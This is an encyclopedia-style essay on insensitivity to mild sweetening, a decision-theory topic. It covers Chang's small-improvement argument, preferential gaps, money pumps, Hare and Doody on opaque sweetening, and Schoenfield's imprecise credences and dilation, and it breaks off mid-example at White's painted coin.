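# Insensitivity to mild sweetening: when a small sure benefit does not break a tie

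## When a small improvement does not settle a choice

A person is insensitive to mild sweetening when they have no preference between two options, one of the options gets slightly better, and they still have no preference. This means the options were not exactly tied, because a small improvement would break an exact tie, as a grain tips a balanced scale. Philosophers and decision theorists use this pattern, and a similar one in beliefs, to argue that rational attitudes can have gaps. Philosophers disagree about what state the person is in and whether a reasonable person can be in it.

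In *Hard Choices Made Harder*, the philosopher Ryan Doody describes a choice between two free holidays, an adventurous skiing trip in the Alps (A) and a relaxing trip to the beach (B). There are good things about each, and you prefer neither. Suppose the skiing trip now comes with $20 (A+). You would obviously prefer A+ to A, but you may still have no preference between A+ and B. You may also have no preference if the $20 comes with the beach trip instead.

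An agent is *indifferent* between two options when it regards them as exactly equal, so that any improvement to one makes the agent prefer that one. An agent that neither prefers one of two options nor is indifferent between them has a *preferential gap*, and preferences with at least one such gap are *incomplete*. *Mild sweetening* is a small improvement to an option, such as one that turns A into A+. An agent is insensitive to it when the agent has no preference between A and B, prefers A+ to A, and still has no preference between A+ and B. Caspar Hare (2010) describes the attitude in these terms in *Take the sugar* and adds that it can be turbulent, a "tortured ambivalence".

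Indifference cannot produce this pattern if preferences are transitive. Write X ≽ Y when an agent either prefers X to Y or is indifferent between them. Transitivity then means that X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z together bring X ≽ Z with them. Take an agent who is indifferent between A and B and who prefers A+ to A:

1. A+ ≽ A and A ≽ B, so A+ ≽ B.
2. If B ≽ A+ held too, then A ≽ B and B ≽ A+ would give A ≽ A+, which contradicts the preference for A+ over A.
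3. So A+ ≽ B holds and B ≽ A+ does not, which means that the agent prefers A+ to B.

Anyone who prefers neither holiday, and who does not come to prefer the sweetened one, was therefore not indifferent to begin with.

### From the pattern to incomparability

Ruth Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, named this reasoning the small-improvement argument and stated it in terms of value. If A is neither better nor worse than B, and A+ is better than A but not better than B, then A and B are not equally good. Her example compares a career as a corporate lawyer with one as a philosopher, with details chosen so that neither seems better. Adding $1,000 to the lawyer's salary improves the legal career but does not seem to make it better than the philosophical one.

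Chang credits the argument to Ronald de Sousa, who published it in 1974, and after him to Joseph Raz and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, Leonard Savage had already hinted at the idea in 1954, and R. Duncan Luce presented a version in 1958 that he attributed to Howard Raiffa. In de Sousa's example, a woman has no preference between her virtue and $1,000, and she doesn't prefer $1,500 to her virtue either. He concluded that the alternatives were incomparable.

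That last step also assumes that "better", "worse" and "equally good" are the only ways two things can compare. Chang rejects this assumption. Suppose that Mozart and Michelangelo are not equally creative, and that neither is more creative than the other. Imagine a line of sculptors that starts with Michelangelo, each slightly worse than the last in one respect, and ends with someone plainly less creative than Mozart. Mozart is comparable with that last sculptor. Chang holds that one small change in one respect cannot make a comparable pair incomparable, so Mozart is comparable with every sculptor in the line, including Michelangelo. She concludes that the two stand in a fourth relation, which she calls "on a par".

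Whether two holidays are incomparable or on a par, the person choosing between them neither prefers one nor is indifferent. This gap in preference alone does not prevent a sensible choice, because the person can take any option as long as they prefer nothing else on offer to it. If A, A+ and B are all available, this rules out A, since they prefer A+ to it, and leaves A+ and B. *Small amendment arguments* discusses the small-improvement argument alongside two related arguments and concludes that none of the three need reveal a problem for rational choice.

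### Other explanations of the pattern

Perhaps one option is better, or the two are equal, and the chooser simply can't tell. Donald Regan pressed this objection against Raz: in a hard case, a rational person should judge only that they are uncertain. Chang answers with a cup of coffee and a cup of jasmine tea. You taste both, and neither tastes better to you. A slightly more fragrant jasmine would taste better than the first jasmine but still no better than the coffee. Here there is no hidden fact to be ignorant of, since you are the authority on what tastes better to you. (Jeff McMahan objected that the memory of the first drink fades while you try the second, so Chang offers two dresses hanging side by side.)

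Careers are harder, because nobody has the authority to say which career is better. Chang's version of the argument for careers doesn't depend on a judgment about any particular pair. A large enough salary cut makes career X worse than a very different career Y, and a large enough raise makes it better. Assuming that no single dollar takes X from worse than Y to better than Y, there is some salary in between at which X is neither. X can't be exactly equal to Y at that salary, because then fifty cents less would make it worse and fifty cents more would make it better, and a single dollar would take X from worse to better after all.

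Ignorance also doesn't fully explain the pattern. Suppose you don't know how much you would enjoy either holiday but can assign exact probabilities to the possibilities. Then each holiday has an expected value, the average of its possible values weighted by their probabilities. If the two expected values are equal, adding $20 to either holiday makes it the better choice, and if they are unequal, you already had a reason to prefer one. Ignorance explains the pattern only if you also can't work out the expected values, or have no exact probabilities to use. The second explanation reintroduces a gap, this time in your beliefs.

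A different worry is that "one dollar never makes the difference" sounds like "one hair never makes the difference between bald and not bald", the premise of a famous bad argument. John Broome thinks hard cases are also due to vagueness. On his view, "better than" is vague, and in a hard case it is neither true nor false that the skiing is better, whereas a believer in incomparability says that it is false. His argument depends on what he calls the collapsing principle: if it is false that B is better than A, and not false that A is better than B, then A is better than B. Suppose we keep adding money to the skiing trip. If there were a zone where neither trip was better, we would expect its upper edge to be blurred, with a stretch where the beach is definitely not better and it is unclear whether the skiing is. But by the collapsing principle, the skiing is better throughout that stretch.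 The zone would then end at an exact dollar amount, which is hard to believe if "better" is vague.

Erik Carlson (2004), in *Broome's argument against value incomparability*, finds the principle dubious, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several later counterexamples to it. But vagueness could still be the right diagnosis even if the principle is false. Nicolas Espinoza, in *The small improvement argument*, objects more modestly that the argument cannot be used to distinguish incomparability from vagueness. This seems right, because either would leave a person unwilling to call A+ better than B. Chang replies that the two call for different resolutions. We may stipulate whether a borderline bald man is bald, but a coin flip can't properly settle which of two careers is better.

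Johan Gustafsson and Espinoza raised a different objection in 2010. They argued that there may be reasons to accept each premise, but that these reasons conflict and so don't support all the premises together. This might happen with $20. If your only reason for thinking that the money can't settle the choice between skiing and the beach is that $20 is too little to care about, that reason also counts against preferring A+ to A. A defender can answer by choosing a bonus that plainly matters in its own right, since the argument doesn't require A+ to be only slightly better than A.

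### Experiments with small bonuses

Messerli and Reuter (2016), in *Hard cases of comparison*, tested for this pattern in people recruited online. They gave 99 participants a hard case, a successful career as a lawyer or as an artist, and 97 an easy one, a career at either of two similar law firms. Each participant first compared the two careers, then compared them again with two extra holidays added to the first, and finally compared the first career with the extra holidays to the same career without them.

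In the easy case, 78 of those who had preferred neither firm switched to the one with the extra holidays, and only 9 still preferred neither. In the hard case, 42 people preferred neither career at first, and 33 of them (79%) still preferred neither after the bonus. Of those 33, 20 also said the legal career was better with the holidays than without, so about a fifth of the hard-case group gave the complete pattern. Messerli and Reuter describe these 20 people as violating transitivity, but they broke a stronger rule, which incomplete preferences need not satisfy. Their answers conflict with transitivity as defined above only if "neither better nor worse" means "equal".

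*How Not to Characterise a Hard Choice*, Reuter and Messerli's 2017 follow-up, gives less support to the small-improvement argument. This time 151 participants named their own pairs of drinks, events or courses of study, and the bonus was a 5% discount on one of the pair. Among those who still had no preference after the discount, only 6 of 21 then said that the discounted drink was better than the same drink at full price. The figures were 3 of 14 for events and 17 of 29 for courses. Yet when the researchers asked a separate group only that last question, without the hard choice first, between 85% and 91% preferred the discount. People who have just disregarded a small bonus in one comparison often disregard it in the next, especially when little is at stake. This looks much like the conflict that Gustafsson and Espinoza described, although it may also be ordinary reluctance to change one's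 answer halfway through a survey.

The follow-up also included a question about whether a coin toss is an appropriate way to decide. In all three hard cases a majority (52% to 79%) said it was, about the same share as among people for whom the discount had broken the tie. This doesn't undermine Chang's reply to the vagueness view, since she denies that a coin can settle which option is *better*, and the survey question was about how to decide which one to take.

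All of these were imagined choices. In a laboratory experiment on choices without risk, Georgios Gerasimou (2021) let subjects pick several items from a menu, which helps separate indifference from indecision. Subjects had to choose in one version and could put the choice off in another.

### Which assumption to give up

Even if the pattern is real and rational people can show it, the small-improvement argument does not refute completeness by itself, as Thomas Raleigh points out in *The Argument From Small Improvement is a Red Herring*. The argument assumes transitivity and concludes that preferences are incomplete. With the same holidays, one can instead assume that preferences are complete, infer that an agent who prefers neither A nor B must be indifferent between them, and conclude that transitivity fails.

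Part of the answer to Raleigh is about the meaning of "indifferent". If being indifferent means regarding two options as exactly equal, then any improvement breaks indifference by definition, and Doody reads the principle in roughly this way. Someone who keeps completeness and drops transitivity has to use "indifferent" for a looser state, which everyone else calls a gap. Doody also notes that theorists since von Neumann and Morgenstern have often assumed completeness for mathematical convenience, without defending it as a demand of rationality. Transitivity, by contrast, has a famous defence, the money pump. An agent who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay for each swap and end up with the original option and less money. Raleigh is still right that the case against completeness relies on arguments like this one, and there is also a money pump argument against incomplete preferences.

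### A gap as a set of rankings

A utility function gives each option a number, with higher numbers for options the agent prefers. A single function can't represent a gap, because it must either rank one option higher or rank the two equally, but a set of functions can. Each function in the set is a *completion*, which keeps all the agent's preferences and fills every gap. The agent prefers X to Y when every completion ranks X higher, is indifferent when every completion ranks them equally, and has a gap when completions rank them differently.

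Two completions are enough for the holidays:

| | A | B | A with a bonus of 1 | A with a bonus of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First completion | 10 | 6 | 11 | 15 |
| Second completion | 6 | 10 | 7 | 11 |

A bonus of 1 raises A on both completions, so the agent prefers A+ to A. But B still beats A+ on the second completion, 10 to 7, so the agent has no preference between A+ and B. A bonus of 5 would put A ahead of B on both completions, and the agent would then prefer A with the bonus. The sweetening therefore has to be mild, since any bonus above 4 settles the choice in this example. Averaging the two completions would remove the insensitivity, because A and B would each score 8 and even the smallest bonus would make the agent prefer A+.

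In *Of marbles and matchsticks*, Harvey Lederman describes a collector, Mira, with such preferences. She can't decide whether to trade two marbles for four matchsticks, and adding a fifth matchstick doesn't help, but she would happily trade one matchstick for a hundred marbles. Suppose that a marble is worth a third of a matchstick on one of her completions and three matchsticks on another. Two marbles are then worth two-thirds of a matchstick on the first and six matchsticks on the second, so she can't decide when offered four or five matchsticks but would accept seven.

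The same device works for belief. If a person has *imprecise credences*, their degrees of belief are represented by a set of probability functions, called their *representor*, rather than just one. If some of these functions give a hypothesis a higher probability than its rival and others give it a lower one, the person regards neither as more likely. A small piece of evidence can shift every function slightly without making them all rank the two hypotheses the same way.

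In *Difficult Decisions*, Yoram Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025) looked for this kind of imprecision with real money. Their subjects bet on which of two shapes was larger. For each bet, subjects stated what chance of winning a lottery would need to offer to match it, and they could give a range instead of a single number. They could also split their final choice between the two bets. Answering "45% to 55%" for both bets and then splitting evenly is inconsistent with even very general models of complete preferences. Many choices were consistent with a single probability, but those that weren't were often inconsistent with the general models too. Halevy and colleagues suggest that a simpler model, adapted from Truman Bewley, accounts for these choices. In that model, a person prefers a bet only if it is better under every probability function in a set. The experiment did not test the effect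 of adding a small bonus to a bet, so it is evidence for gaps in preferences but not direct evidence for insensitivity to sweetening.

### Swapping A+ for B and B for A

The money pump starts with someone who has a gap between the holidays and holds A+, the skiing trip with $20. A trader offers B in exchange, and since the holder prefers neither, they may accept. The trader then offers A for B. If the holder accepts again, they have the skiing trip without the $20. Reuter and Messerli describe Martin Peterson's version, which adds a third step where the holder pays a little to trade A for A+, and the cycle can then repeat.

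On each completion, one of the two swaps, A+ for B or B for A, is a loss. On the first, A is worth 10 and B is worth 6. The bonus of 1 makes A+ worth 11, so swapping A+ for B is a loss. On the second, A+ is worth 7 and B is worth 10, so that swap is a gain, but swapping B for A is a loss because A is worth only 6. Neither swap is a loss on both completions, so an agent who objects to a swap only if it is a loss on every completion has no objection to either.

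This trap is weaker than the one for circular preferences, where the agent prefers every swap, because here the agent is free to refuse. So the objection must be that rational preferences shouldn't even *permit* a sure loss. Peterson proposes choosing at random whenever there is a preference gap. The loss is then uncertain, but an agent who flips a fair coin at each offer still has a one in four chance of going from A+ to A, and a trader who can repeat the offers can keep making them until that happens.

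A better approach is to leave the preferences alone and add a rule against accepting any option worse than one already given up. After trading A+ for B, the holder turns down A because it is worse than A+, and keeps the beach. In a chain of trades of any length, the holder can't end up with an option worse than the first, because the rule forbids accepting it.

The rule has drawbacks. If the beach resort closes after the first swap, the only choices left are A and staying at home. Both are worse than A+, so the rule as worded forbids both and needs an exception for cases where nothing better remains. A holder who could see the closure coming should have kept A+, which takes foresight as well as a good memory. The rule also makes the past matter. If two people with the same tastes hold B and the trader offers each of them A, the one who started with B may accept, but the one who gave up A+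 must refuse. Refusing differs from the sunk-cost fallacy, though it can look similar. People who commit that fallacy stick with a bad choice because of what they have already spent on it, and end up with something they like less than the alternative. The person who refuses A keeps B, which they like no less than A.

It is harder to decide how far back the rule should reach. Next year the same person may have to choose between skiing and the beach again, with no $20 involved, and surely they may go skiing. If last year's A+ still counted as an option they gave up, the rule would forbid that. So the rule needs a criterion for where one series of choices ends and another begins, and the person's preferences do not supply one.

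## Two closed boxes, one with money added

Someone with a preferential gap between a skiing trip and a beach trip may take either when they can see both, even if one comes with an extra $20. Hare raised a harder case, in which the person can't see which prize they are taking. In Doody's version, which uses the same two holidays, someone tosses a fair coin out of your sight. On heads they put the voucher for the skiing trip (A) in a Larger box and the voucher for the beach trip (B) in a Regular box, and on tails they do the reverse. They close both boxes and add $20 to the Larger one. You may take one box home.

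| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Larger box with $20 | A + $20 | B + $20 |
| Regular box | B | A |

You have no preference between the trips, and adding $20 to either one doesn't change that. The puzzle, which philosophers call *opaque sweetening*, is whether you must take the Larger box or may take either.

### The argument for taking the $20

Suppose you judge each box by its *prospect*, meaning its possible outcomes and their probabilities. The Regular box offers an even chance of skiing or the beach. The Larger box offers the same chance plus $20 either way, so you should take it.

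Hare calls this way of judging options *prospectism*, and he cautiously accepts it. To apply it to someone with gaps, calculate each option's expected value separately on every completion of their preferences. They should prefer an option if it does better on all of them. With the completions used earlier for the holidays, and a bonus of 1, the boxes score as follows:

| | Larger box with the bonus | Regular box |
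|---|---|---|
| Skiing worth 10, beach worth 6 | (11 + 7) / 2 = 9 | (6 + 10) / 2 = 8 |
| Skiing worth 6, beach worth 10 | (7 + 11) / 2 = 9 | (10 + 6) / 2 = 8 |

The result doesn't depend on these numbers. On any completion, each box before the bonus is worth half the value of A plus half the value of B, so the boxes differ only by the bonus. A single cent is therefore enough to settle the choice between closed boxes, while in the open choice the bonus had to be above 4.

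### The argument for taking either

If the coin landed heads, the Larger box holds the skiing trip with $20 and the Regular box holds the beach trip. If it landed tails, the trips are swapped, but the $20 is still in the Larger box. In both cases you have no preference between what the two boxes hold, and you know this before you open them. If a friend peeked and told you which trip was where, you would have no preference whatever the friend said, so it seems odd to insist that you must have one now.

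Doody states this idea as the *Never Worse Principle*: if in no possible state you would prefer Y's outcome to X's, rationality does not require you to prefer Y to X. The Regular box is never worse than the Larger box with $20, so you may take the Regular box.

### Four principles that cannot all hold

Doody turns the conflict into a proof by adding a third option, the Larger box without the money. This box contains A if the coin lands heads and B if it lands tails.

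1. *Neutrality*: if two options offer the same outcomes with the same probabilities, you must be indifferent between them. The Larger box without the money and the Regular box both offer an even chance of A or B, so you must be indifferent between these two.
2. *Strict Dominance*: if you prefer X's outcome to Y's in every state, you must prefer X to Y. So you must prefer the Larger box with $20 to the Larger box without it.
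3. *Sensitivity to Sweetening*: if you prefer X to Y, you must also prefer X to anything you regard as exactly equal to Y. So you must prefer the Larger box with $20 to the Regular box.
4. By the Never Worse Principle, rationality does not require that preference, which contradicts step 3.

No decision theory that allows gaps like yours can satisfy all four principles. Sensitivity to Sweetening is hard to give up, because it concerns exact ties and nearly defines "indifferent". Strict Dominance seems safe to keep as long as your choice doesn't affect the coin. Most of the dispute is therefore over whether to reject Neutrality or the Never Worse Principle.

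Someone might object to Neutrality by saying that skiing after heads and skiing after tails are different outcomes. Doody answers that a description of an outcome should include everything the chooser cares about, and this chooser doesn't care how the coin landed. Another response to the puzzle is to deny that rational people have gaps in their preferences, since it can't arise for someone whose preferences are complete and transitive.

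### What you could say for the Regular box

Hare defends taking the money on the grounds that every reason you have for taking the Regular box is also a reason for taking the Larger one, which has $20 as well. For example, the Regular box could contain the skiing trip, but so could the Larger box. Doody's *Parity, Prospects, and Predominance* (2019) illustrates this with the example of explaining your choice afterwards. You could mention the money if you took the Larger box, but if you took the Regular box you could mention only its size, which you don't care about.

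Schoenfield (2014) rejects this argument in *Decision Making in the Face of Parity* with a case about charity. You want to give a large sum either to a meals programme for homeless people or to an arts programme in a poor school, and the two outcomes are on a par. One programme's office is to the east and the other's is to the west, but you have forgotten which is which. As you get into your car, you see a man carrying a heavy suitcase eastward, and you could give him a lift. Hare's reasoning implies that you must drive east, but Schoenfield thinks you may go either way.

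She replies that Hare's argument depends on how we count reasons. Helping whichever programme is in the west is a reason to go west but not east, though helping whichever programme is in the east is a matching reason to go east. The lift decides the matter if these two reasons balance exactly, but it may not if they are only on a par, so the disagreement is now mostly about which of these is true. She also points out that reasons don't simply add up, since a new reason can weaken an old one. That is true in general, but it is hard to see why giving a man a lift would weaken the case for school art.

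### Caring about value

Schoenfield's main argument rests on a principle she calls LINK: if you are rationally certain that one option will bring about more value than the other, you must choose it, and if you are rationally certain that neither will bring about more value than the other, you may choose either. She restricts LINK to choices where only value is at stake. She argues that we care about expected value only because it helps us get what is actually valuable. You know that driving east won't lead to a better outcome than driving west, so a theory that requires you to drive east has an "expected-value fetish", like a doctor who insists on spinach over kale when everyone knows that neither is healthier.

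She grants that many people feel they should help the traveller. In ordinary life, she suggests, we can rarely rule out that two prizes are equally good or that one is better, and when we can't, the bonus is worth taking. We may intuitively follow that habit in a case where it doesn't belong.

Doody doubts that decision theory as such needs LINK. In Newcomb's problem, a very reliable predictor has put a million dollars in an opaque box only if it predicted that you would leave behind a second box containing $1,000. Whatever it predicted, taking both boxes gets you $1,000 more than taking only the opaque one. Yet evidential decision theory, a standard form of expected utility theory, recommends taking only the opaque box, because that choice is good evidence that the million is there. Doody thinks evidential decision theory is mistaken, but its existence shows that LINK expresses one of several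 conceptions of rational choice.

Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, challenge the idea that you may adopt the attitude you would have with full information. Suppose you must bet a spoonful of sugar on either heads or tails. You should be indifferent between the two bets now, even though you know you won't be once you learn how the coin landed. So you can't always adopt the attitude you would have with full information, and a defender of LINK has to explain why you can do so when that attitude is a lack of preference.

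Francis and Gustafsson also have a different account of what it means to care about outcomes. Suppose the prizes are a career as a lawyer, which pays better, and a career as a poet, which is more fulfilling. One gamble on a fair coin gives you law on heads and poetry on tails. The other gives you poetry on heads and law on tails, with an extra $1 of salary either way. The gambles are equal in fulfilment, because whatever one gains on heads the other gains on tails. The second gamble is better in pay overall because of the extra dollar, so it is better in one respect you care about and no worse in the other. They accuse their opponents of an "overall-ranking fetish", caring about whether one outcome beats another overall instead of about what makes outcomes good. Their reading of the case seems better, because you lack a preference between the careers only because one pays more and the other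 is more fulfilling, and the coin toss cancels out those differences between the gambles.

### The analogy with dominance

Bales, Cohen and Handfield, in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, defend the freedom to take either box without appealing to the purpose of decision theory. They call an option "competitive" if its outcome is no worse than any alternative's in every state. Their principle, Competitiveness, is that you may always choose a competitive option. They arrive at it through a case where one option gives A+ in both states and another gives A in one state and B in the other. Ordinary dominance reasoning doesn't apply, because of the gap between A+ and B, but they think it's obvious that you should take the A+. They explain this by a stronger principle, that when some options are competitive and others aren't, you must choose a competitive one.

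The verdict is less obvious than they suggest. If the states are equally likely, then on the completion that values skiing at 6 and the beach at 10, a sure A+ is worth 7 and the gamble is worth 8. The stronger principle also leads in circles, as an example from Francis and Gustafsson shows:

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | A+ | B | A |
| Gamble 2 | A | A+ | B |
| Gamble 3 | B | A | A+ |

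Gamble 1 beats Gamble 2 in State 1, and you have no preference between their outcomes in the other states. In the same way, Gamble 2 beats Gamble 3 in State 2, and Gamble 3 beats Gamble 1 in State 3. If you followed the stronger principle for each pair, you would have to switch to another gamble whichever one you held.

Competitiveness avoids this problem because it only permits choices, but it then loses some of its support from the analogy. Doody explains where the analogy fails. When two options are each at least as good as the other in every state, you are indifferent between their outcomes in every state, so it can't matter which you take. Neither box is ever worse than the other, but you aren't indifferent between their contents in either state, so something else, such as $20, could still decide between them.

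### Stochastic dominance and the Sure-Thing Principle

Francis and Gustafsson begin their defence of neutrality with two gambles for money. One pays $4 on heads and $2 on tails, and the other pays $1 on heads and $3 on tails. Anyone who likes money should take the first, even though the second pays more on tails, because the first gives an even chance of $4 or $2 and the second an even chance of $3 or $1. It doesn't matter which amount goes with which side of the coin.

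Under the general rule of *stochastic dominance*, you must prefer X to Y if, for every outcome, X gives you at least as high a chance of something at least as good, and for some outcome a higher chance. Doody reports that Ralf Bader supports taking the $20 on this ground. Both boxes give you a 50% chance of something at least as good as the plain skiing trip, and likewise for the plain beach trip. But the Larger box also gives you a 50% chance of something at least as good as skiing with $20, and the Regular box gives you no chance of that.

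A defender of the Never Worse Principle can reply that the example with dollars contains no gaps and so proves nothing about cases that do. Francis and Gustafsson therefore try to derive the verdict on the boxes from gambles without gaps. Imagine winning the skiing trip on one side of the coin and nothing on the other. A skiing trip is better than nothing in every way you care about, so you should be indifferent about which side wins it. The same is true of the beach trip. Now take three equally likely states and four gambles:

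| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | skiing | beach | nothing |
| Gamble 2 | nothing | beach | skiing |
| Gamble 3 | beach | nothing | skiing |
| Gamble 4 | beach | skiing | nothing |

Each gamble differs from the next only in that one trip and "nothing" swap states. The *Sure-Thing Principle* lets you ignore any state in which two gambles have the same outcome, so you are indifferent between each gamble and the next, and by transitivity between Gamble 1 and Gamble 4. Those two have the same outcome in State 3, so you can ignore that state too. The remaining choice is between skiing in State 1 with the beach in State 2, and the reverse. This is the choice between the boxes before anyone adds money. Since you are indifferent between them, adding $20 to one box must make you prefer it.

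Some people criticize the Sure-Thing Principle because it rules out a pattern of choices between lotteries that Maurice Allais described and many people find reasonable. Francis and Gustafsson think those choices are irrational.

### Two buttons

Doody's *Opaque Sweetening and Transitivity* argues that any plausible theory for agents with gaps in their preferences that obeys the Never Worse Principle will violate transitivity. The argument uses two buttons and a fair coin. If you press the first button, you win the skiing trip on heads, and if you don't, you win it on tails. If you press the second, you win the beach trip on tails, and if you don't, you win it on heads. Because the coin is fair, you are indifferent about pressing either button. Having one trip doesn't change what the other is worth to you.

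Pressing neither button gives you the beach on heads and skiing on tails, which is the Regular box. Pressing both gives you skiing on heads and the beach on tails, which is the Larger box without the money. So you can get from one box to the other in two steps, each of which leaves you exactly indifferent. Neither step requires you to compare skiing with the beach, the comparison that opponents of Neutrality object to. If you are still free to refuse the Larger box when it has $20 in it, then two exactly neutral steps must together have produced a gap in your preferences between the boxes.

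Doody thinks defenders of the Never Worse Principle should accept this and give up transitivity. That exposes them to money pumps, although people with gaps already face the one in which they swap A+ for B and then B for A. Peterson's *Prospectism and the weak money pump argument* (2015) uses that sequence to argue against prospectism, and Kaivanto's *Ensemble prospectism* (2017) proposes a refinement that avoids it.

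### Paying to avoid a die roll

Prospectism has a cost of its own. Doody changes the case so that you can either pay $2.50 for the Larger box and its $20, or let a fair die choose your box for free:

| | Die shows 1 | Die shows 2 to 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | Trip in the Larger box + $17.50 | Trip in the Larger box + $17.50 |
| Roll | Trip in the Regular box | Trip in the Larger box + $20 |

If the die shows 1, rolling gets you the other trip without the money, and you don't prefer what you would have had by paying. On any other number, rolling gets you the same trip and $2.50 more. So rolling can't turn out worse, and it has a five-in-six chance of turning out better. Yet prospectism requires you to pay, because the average bonus is $16.67 if you roll and $17.50 if you pay.

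Hare's defence is less help here, since you have a reason to roll: you will probably be $2.50 better off. A prospectist can answer by assessing the money and the trips separately, as Francis and Gustafsson do with pay and fulfilment. The coin gives you the same chance of each trip whether or not you roll. As for the money, rolling is a bad bet, with a five in six chance of gaining $2.50 and a one in six chance of losing $17.50.

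Doody uses this case to prove a second inconsistency, without relying on Neutrality or the full Never Worse Principle. By the same reasoning as in the button case, you must prefer paying to having the Regular box with a sure $17, because paying leaves you 50 cents more. You must prefer the sure $17 to a five in six chance of $20.25, because that chance is worth $16.875 on average. And you must prefer the Regular box with that chance to rolling, which offers the same chances of each trip but 25 cents less when you win. By transitivity, you must pay. Anyone who thinks you may roll has to reject transitivity or one of these steps, each of which is more secure than the temptation to roll.

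### A sure package against a gamble

Lederman, whose collector Mira trades marbles for matchsticks, has a separate puzzle that involves no sweetening. *Negative Dominance* is the rule that you should prefer one gamble to another only if you prefer at least one of its outcomes to at least one of the other's. Lederman argues that, when people have gaps like Mira's, this rule conflicts with other natural constraints on preferences between gambles. One is Independence, which says that mixing two gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportions, doesn't change which you prefer. Francis and Gustafsson respond by rejecting Negative Dominance, with a job offer as their counterexample. You can have $160,000 a year with 35 days of holiday, or toss a coin between $100,000 with 55 days and $200,000 with 5 days. The toss averages $150,000 and 30 days, so the sure package is better on both counts.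 But suppose a day off is worth $1,000 on one of your completions and $4,000 on another. The high-salary package beats the sure one on the first, $205,000 to $195,000, and the long-holiday package beats it on the second, $320,000 to $300,000. So you prefer the sure package to the toss, by $15,000 on the first completion and $30,000 on the second, even though you don't prefer it to either of the toss's outcomes.

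## A detective, two suspects and one more witness

Evidence can work like the extra $20, supporting one hypothesis without making it the more likely of two. Schoenfield (2012), in *Chilling out on epistemic rationality*, imagines a detective who is sure that either Smith or Jones committed a crime but has an enormous file to weigh. Of 103 eyewitnesses, 68 say that Smith did it, but Jones left footprints at the scene. Only Smith has an alibi, and only Jones has a clean record. The gun belonged to Smith, but a lie detector that is right 71% of the time points to Jones. After reading the whole file, the detective is not more confident in either suspect's guilt than in the other's.

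The detective then learns that 69 eyewitnesses named Smith, not 68. This is evidence against Smith, but Schoenfield doesn't think it should make the detective more confident of Smith's guilt than of Jones's. If the detective had known about all 69 from the start, they would have been just as unable to say which suspect was more likely to be guilty. The order in which you get evidence shouldn't affect what you end up believing, so learning about the last witness later shouldn't lead the detective to suspect Smith more than Jones.

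In her terms, you are *insensitive to mild evidential sweetening* about a hypothesis when:

1. you are no more confident in the hypothesis than in its negation, and no more confident in the negation than in the hypothesis;
2. some piece of evidence supports the hypothesis more than its negation;
3. if you learn that evidence, you are still no more confident in the hypothesis than in its negation.

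No single probability function can represent the detective's attitude, just as no single utility function can represent a preferential gap. The function would have to assign a probability of 0.5 to each suspect's guilt, and any evidence that raised the probability of Smith's guilt would then make him the more likely culprit. Since the detective's attitude is reasonable, Schoenfield concludes that rationality doesn't always require precise credences.

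A coin you believe to be fair is different. You are no more confident of heads than of tails, but if you learn that the coin has a 51% chance of landing heads, you favour heads. You would also have favoured heads if you had known about the bias all along.

A defender of precise credences could explain why the extra witness seems to change nothing by saying that the detective does lean one way, with a credence of perhaps 0.53 in Smith's guilt, but can't tell. But Schoenfield's claim is about which attitudes are permissible. To resist it, the defender has to say that someone with this case file and ordinary mental abilities makes a mistake by not leaning either way, which seems far too demanding.

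### What the witness does to a range of credences

Suppose the functions in the detective's representor give Smith's guilt probabilities from 0.4 to 0.6, and the new witness's evidence favours guilt by a ratio of 1.05. That evidence multiplies each function's odds on Smith's guilt by 1.05. At the bottom of the range, the odds rise from 2/3 to 0.7, so the probability rises from 0.4 to about 0.412. At the top, the odds rise from 1.5 to 1.575, so the probability rises from 0.6 to about 0.612.

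Every function now gives a higher probability that Smith did it, but the probabilities still range from below one half to above it, so the detective still has no view about which suspect is more likely to be guilty. Only evidence with a likelihood ratio above 1.5 would raise the probability above one half on every function. That would take nine independent witnesses like this one.

### The suspects in two cells

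Schoenfield adapts Hare's closed boxes to the same crime. A fair coin has decided which suspect goes in which cell. Heads meant Cell 1 for Smith and Cell 2 for Jones, and tails meant the reverse. The detective won't find out who is where until tomorrow. Meanwhile, a witness looks into both cells and says that the person in Cell 1 did it.

Before the witness arrives, every function gives a probability of exactly 0.5 that the culprit is in Cell 1. If a function gives Smith's guilt probability *x*, the culprit is in Cell 1 with probability 0.5*x* + 0.5(1 − *x*), which equals 0.5 for any *x*. A witness with the same ratio of 1.05 therefore raises this probability to 1.05/2.05, or about 0.512, on every function, so the detective should now be more confident that the culprit is in Cell 1.

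Schoenfield also adapts Hare's argument from reasons to fit the two cells. She later rejected that argument for choices, in her charity case, but the calculation here supports the same conclusion without it.

Tomorrow the detective learns whether Smith or Jones is in Cell 1. In either case, the witness has accused the suspect in that cell, and the range for that suspect's guilt is 0.412 to 0.612. The detective therefore knows today that they will have no view about Cell 1 tomorrow.

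That seems to violate the *Reflection* principle, which Bas van Fraassen introduced in 1984. In Schoenfield's wording, if you know that you will rationally have a certain attitude later, without losing any information, you ought to have it now. Tomorrow's detective knows everything that today's does and one thing more, so it seems that today's detective should defer to tomorrow's.

Each function on its own obeys the principle. Briggs, in *Distorted Reflection*, states it roughly as the rule that your credence should equal the credence you expect to have later. Three of the functions give these probabilities that the culprit is in Cell 1:

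| Smith's guilt, before the witness | Today, after the witness | Tomorrow, if Smith is in Cell 1 | Tomorrow, if Jones is in Cell 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.512 | 0.412 | 0.612 |
| 0.5 | 0.512 | 0.512 | 0.512 |
| 0.6 | 0.512 | 0.612 | 0.412 |

The function in the last row assigns almost equal probabilities to Smith and Jones being in Cell 1 (0.502 and 0.498), so its expected credence for tomorrow is 0.512, the same as its credence today. The problem appears only in the range, which widens from a single point to 0.412–0.612 whatever the detective learns. This widening is usually called *dilation*.

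### White's painted coin

Roger White used a case of this kind in 2010 to argue that imprecise credences can't be rational. In the version in Topey's *Coin flips, credences, and the Reflection Principle*, Mark has no evidence about some proposition *p*, so his credence covers the whole range from 0 to 1. Jack knows whether *p* is true. He paints over a fair coin and writes "*p*" on one side and "not *p*" on the other, putting the true one on the heads side. He tosses the coin, and Mark sees it land with "*p*" up.

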